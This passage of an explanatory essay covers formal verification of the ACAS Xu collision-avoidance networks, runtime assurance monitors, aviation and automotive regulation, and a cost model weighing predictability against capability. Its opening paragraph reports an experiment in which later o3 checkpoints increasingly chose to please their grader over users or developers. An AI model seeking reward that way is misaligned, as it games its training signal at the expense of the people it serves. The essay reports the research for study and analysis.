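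Evidence from real language models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then checked which side it took. Later versions were more inclined to please the grader. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find it. The two models differ in size, data and training, so the Olmo result doesn't refute the framework. To test the framework's prediction about variety, researchers would have to train the same model on narrower and broader sets of tasks with equal computation, and forecast the amount of reward seeking before measuring it.

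## Aircraft collision avoidance and the price of predictability

Training a network on varied data can change how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs, but doesn't prove how it will behave. Aviation engineers want proof because one wrong instruction can cause a collision. Researchers have pursued such proofs most thoroughly for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that steers unmanned aircraft away from other aircraft.

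### Forty-five small networks

The system receives the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It can order a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or report "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

Engineers calculated the best instruction for each situation in a large grid and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. A current flight computer described in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) has about half a gigabyte of memory. So the engineers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous instruction, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude, which has nine.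 Each has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. The network scores each instruction, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

The table gives the right answer only at its grid points, and the networks could do something strange in between. Engineers ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, but any number of simulations would leave some inputs untested, so ruling this out requires a proof that covers every input in a region.

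### Checking a whole region at once

A verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) can fix whether each ReLU unit passes its input on or outputs zero. The network then becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can determine whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these settings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one.

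*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier that considers the two cases separately only for units where it has to. For the rest, it calculates limits on each unit's input, which often show that only one case is possible. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each term can be as large as 1, so a verifier that treats the terms separately can only show that the output is at most 2. If it splits the problem at zero, one term is always zero in each half and the other is at most 1, so the output never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

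Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The table shows six of them.

| Situation and required behavior | Networks checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other aircraft directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time |
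| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | Refuted |

When the verifier refutes a property, it returns an input that violates the property. In the last row, that input exposed a real disagreement with the table, which the engineers planned to fix by retraining. The 35 refutations in the third row were harmless because they came from the networks' tendency to repeat their previous instruction. The engineers decided that this was acceptable, so the property had not described what they wanted.

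Each proof applies to one set of weights. If engineers retrain a network, even to fix one mistake, they have to run the verifier again.

### How far verification has scaled

The 41 proofs in the second row took about 110 hours. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs each settled all 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks, proving 139 and refuting 47. The competition's rules allow at most six hours for a whole set of checks. Faster computers explain some of this progress, but the methods have clearly improved too.

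A network's number of weights is a poor predictor of whether a verifier can handle it. The winning program settled all 18 checks on an image network with 138 million weights, but only 123 of 200 on two small vision transformers with about 70,000 weights each. Some of the 18 checks allowed only one pixel to change, and attention is harder to analyze than ReLU units because it isn't piecewise linear.

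Verifiers can also be wrong. One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, but ten of its results on other networks were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The program that finished fourth had 94 such results, and the winner had one. The organizers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean checks mathematical proofs.

Verifying large language models is far out of reach. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The proof is about closing quotation marks, a task that Gao and colleagues studied in their sparse models. It applies only to a specially built version of GPT-2 and a stated set of prompts, and the paper gives a counterexample just outside that set.

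Text also makes verification difficult. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model on one text at a time would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A designer could make proofs easier by limiting how much any change to the input can change the output, as a contraction does. But the same paper argues that such a limit would stop attention from switching sharply between positions, which a model needs to do to follow an algorithm.

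### What provability costs in accuracy

Engineers can train a network to make claims about its behavior easier to prove. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained with recent methods of this kind. In the last column, a picture counts only if the network labels it correctly and the verifier proves that no allowed change to the pixels would alter the label.

| Pictures and largest change to each pixel | Correct | Correct and proved |
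| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2 brightness steps out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Good ordinary networks label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. An engineer who wanted a guarantee against changes of 8 steps, only about 3% of the brightness range, would therefore give up nearly 40 percentage points of accuracy.

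### Collisions that the proofs did not rule out

The ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked concern a single answer from a single network. In flight, the system gives a new instruction every second and switches between networks, and each instruction affects the situation the system faces next. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore examined whether the whole system prevents collisions.

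They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys immediately, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They started from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no safe vertical separation, and worked backward. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and whether a network would have given the instruction that led there. If this chain of earlier positions reached a point where the two aircraft were still out of range of each other, they had found a flight that ends in a near-collision. If no chain did, the system was safe.

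To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid before giving them to the networks. The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. The original system, without rounding, failed in the same way. In one case, the system turned an aircraft back into danger when it was already moving away from the other's path.

Simulation would probably have missed many of these flights. When the aircraft were also changing their vertical separation, a batch of 1.5 million random simulations included only 0.07 unsafe flights on average, so most batches would have included none.

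Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe when the aircraft carrying it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They found a near-collision in the original, unrounded system at 964 feet per second. An engineer who assumed that the proof also applied slightly outside its range would have been wrong.

One failure probably came from how the designers encoded the inputs. An angle just below 180 degrees and one just above −180 degrees describe almost the same direction, but the network receives very different numbers. A few seconds before that near-collision, the angle crossed the 180-degree boundary and the instruction switched from weak left to strong right. Giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle, as Aguilar and colleagues did with their waves, would remove the jump in the input.

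Whole-system proofs are possible for simpler designs. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved safety for two simplified open-source systems modeled on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu.

### Storing the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues use a different structure for those two open-source systems. They run the network on every point of the original table and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. When running, the system checks these stored exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds no match. Its output therefore matches the table at every grid point, regardless of how accurate the network is.

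Storing the network's errors as a list of exceptions takes memory. If a table has 10 million entries and the network gets 97% of them right, the list must hold 300,000 exceptions. At 99.5%, it must hold 50,000. In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% right, and the combined system was nearly 1,000 times smaller than the table for horizontal avoidance and more than ten times smaller for vertical avoidance.

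The guarantee holds only at the grid points, so engineers still have to justify what happens between them. It also requires a table of correct answers for every situation, which nobody has for driving in fog or answering questions.

### A simple controller in reserve

If engineers can't prove that a controller is safe, they can prove that a separate system will intervene in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a tight turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, leveled the wings and pulled up.

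In this design, called runtime assurance, a monitor watches the main controller, which can be a person or a neural network, and hands control to a simple, trusted backup when the aircraft gets close to a limit. The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. For example, a backup that takes over when a car is two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour can't prevent the crash.

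A car travelling at 30 meters per second, with brakes that slow it by 6 meters per second every second, needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 meters to stop. If the monitor checks twice a second, the car can travel another 15 meters before braking starts, so the monitor must start braking at least 90 meters from an obstacle. As long as these figures are right and the sensors work, the car will stop in time whatever the neural network outputs. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, the car needs 165 meters, and a monitor set for 90 would act too late. Unfamiliar conditions can therefore make the monitor fail too, although an engineer can reduce the risk by designing it for bad roads.

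Because the proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, engineers hope to retrain or replace that controller without repeating the safety argument. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), nobody had stated precisely when this is possible, and one widely used way of certifying such systems violates the necessary conditions.

A monitor also has to be simple enough to verify, which limits what it can do. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of monitors a major bottleneck. A cautious monitor that keeps taking over may be safe, but it leaves much of the main controller's ability unused.

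The backup should also differ from the main controller. If five retrained copies behave alike on unfamiliar inputs, their behavior is easier to forecast, but they will also fail alike, so engineers can't use four of them to catch the fifth's mistakes. Nuclear engineers have the same problem with identical copies of control software. According to *GURU* (2026), these shared faults are their main concern about common failures, and the established defense is to use different designs.

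### What the authorities ask for

Aviation and automotive authorities ask developers to state where a system will operate and to provide evidence that it is safe there. They don't generally ask for a proof about every possible input.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that introducing AI must not lower the level of safety the agency expects. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask what a system is for, what it should not be used for, how its developers chose the training data, how they verified that the model generalizes, and how they will notice if conditions change after deployment. Authorities need more evidence when an error would be more serious. A tool may need no approval of its own if something else fully and independently checks its output.

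Christensen and colleagues describe more technical demands in EASA's guidance. These include measurable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data, and evidence that it behaves stably throughout its intended operating conditions, including in rare cases. Statistical tests alone are not enough. Developers have shown that some learned systems can meet conventional aviation standards, but only up to the third of five severity levels.

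Many of the rules are still drafts. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for systems that assist people or work with them, and in June 2026 it published a new version of its guidance for comment. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that EASA left reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI for later, so the first rules won't cover many designs that might combine learning with explicit structure. A joint standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE was also still in development in November 2026, according to *GURU*.

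For cars, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It describes how a manufacturer can argue that a vehicle's AI poses no "unreasonable risk", a much weaker standard than proof. It includes chapters on safety requirements, the choice of architecture, training data, testing and monitoring on the road. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

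### When a weaker system is worth having

An invented example shows how to weigh predictability against capability. Two systems each handle 1,000,000 operations, of which 10,000 (1%) are unfamiliar. System A fails on 1,000 of the unfamiliar cases without warning, and each failure causes a loss of 100 units. System B fails on 4,000, but it flags 3,800 of these in time for a person or a backup to take over, so each of those causes a loss of 5 units. The other 200 cause a loss of 100 units each.

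- A costs 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 units.
- B costs 3,800 × 5 + 200 × 100 = 39,000 units.

B fails four times as often but costs 61,000 units less. That advantage disappears if B is also slightly worse on familiar cases. If each extra error on these cases costs 10 units, 6,100 extra errors cancel the advantage, which is about 0.6% of the 990,000 familiar cases.

The answer depends heavily on how bad an unflagged failure is.

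| Cost of an unflagged failure | Total for A | Total for B | Extra familiar errors that cancel B's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100,000 | 39,000 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 219,000 | 7.9% |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,019,000 | 80.6% |

A designer could accept a large loss of quality for the sake of predictability in a system that steers aircraft, but almost none in one that recommends films. The classifiers with provable labels lost far more than 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, so by this measure they would make sense only where a failure is very serious.

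B's advantage also depends on its warnings. If B flagged fewer than about 79% of its failures, it would do worse than A even if it made no extra errors on familiar inputs. And if engineers could build a monitor that caught 95% of A's failures, the same share that B's warnings catch of its own, A's total would be only 950 × 5 + 50 × 100 = 9,750 units. A capable network with a good monitor would then do better than a weaker network that is predictable without one. But engineers have to know how A fails before they can build such a monitor, and A's failures may follow no pattern.

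### Should general-purpose AI pay this price?

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who long led AI research at Meta, thinks safety should come from the architecture. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of actions it is considering, then chooses the actions that minimize a cost function. Designers fix part of that function, and training can't change it. He has since described guardrails as further objectives that every plan must satisfy. LeCun expects such systems to become more capable than language models, so he doesn't regard this as a sacrifice.

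The guardrails would be a hard restriction rather than a preference that training might override. But the system would apply them to its own predictions, so if the learned model wrongly predicted that an action would hurt nobody, the guardrails would allow it. The ambulance that mistook a pedestrian for a red light had the same problem, except that its error was in perception rather than prediction.

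Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask for more in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification within that model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, and the model can allow for uncertainty. Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex, is a co-author.

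In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can model the most worrying dangers accurately enough. For example, proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a model of the human body far beyond current science. Supporters of formal verification can reply that a cautious model doesn't need every detail. An engineer who assumes the worst about the road can prove, without modeling each patch of ice, that a car will stop.

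The experience with ACAS Xu mostly supports Dickson's view. Two aircraft are about as simple as a physical system gets, yet Bak and Tran had to idealize the sensors and the flying, and one of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked did not describe what the engineers wanted. AI systems that write machine-checkable proofs, as Claude has for software libraries, should reduce the work of verification, but a person still has to judge whether the specification and the model of the world are right.

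A more modest option is runtime assurance around a general-purpose model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) separates a model's capability from its authority. The model can propose anything, but it keeps control of a machine only while a monitor confirms that this is safe. This suits a robot or a drone, where engineers can calculate a stopping distance. An equivalent limit is much harder to define for a model that gives legal advice or writes code.

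Competition makes all of these proposals harder to adopt. Weight-sparse training can multiply computing costs by 100 or more, and designs fitted to one task usually do worse on others, so a company that accepts these drawbacks alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. The company also may not have to pay for all the harm its system causes. In the first version of the cost example, suppose the developer bears only 20 of the 100 units that each unflagged failure costs, and other people bear the rest. System A then costs the developer 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 units, and B costs it 3,800 × 5 + 200 × 20 = 23,000. The developer will choose A, although B does much less damage overall.

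Aviation avoids much of this problem because every manufacturer needs certification, so none can gain an advantage by skipping safety costs. In the US and Europe, a developer can release a general-purpose language model without a comparable certificate. Liability could also change the developer's choice. In this example, B becomes cheaper for the developer once the developer has to pay about 24 of the 100 units.
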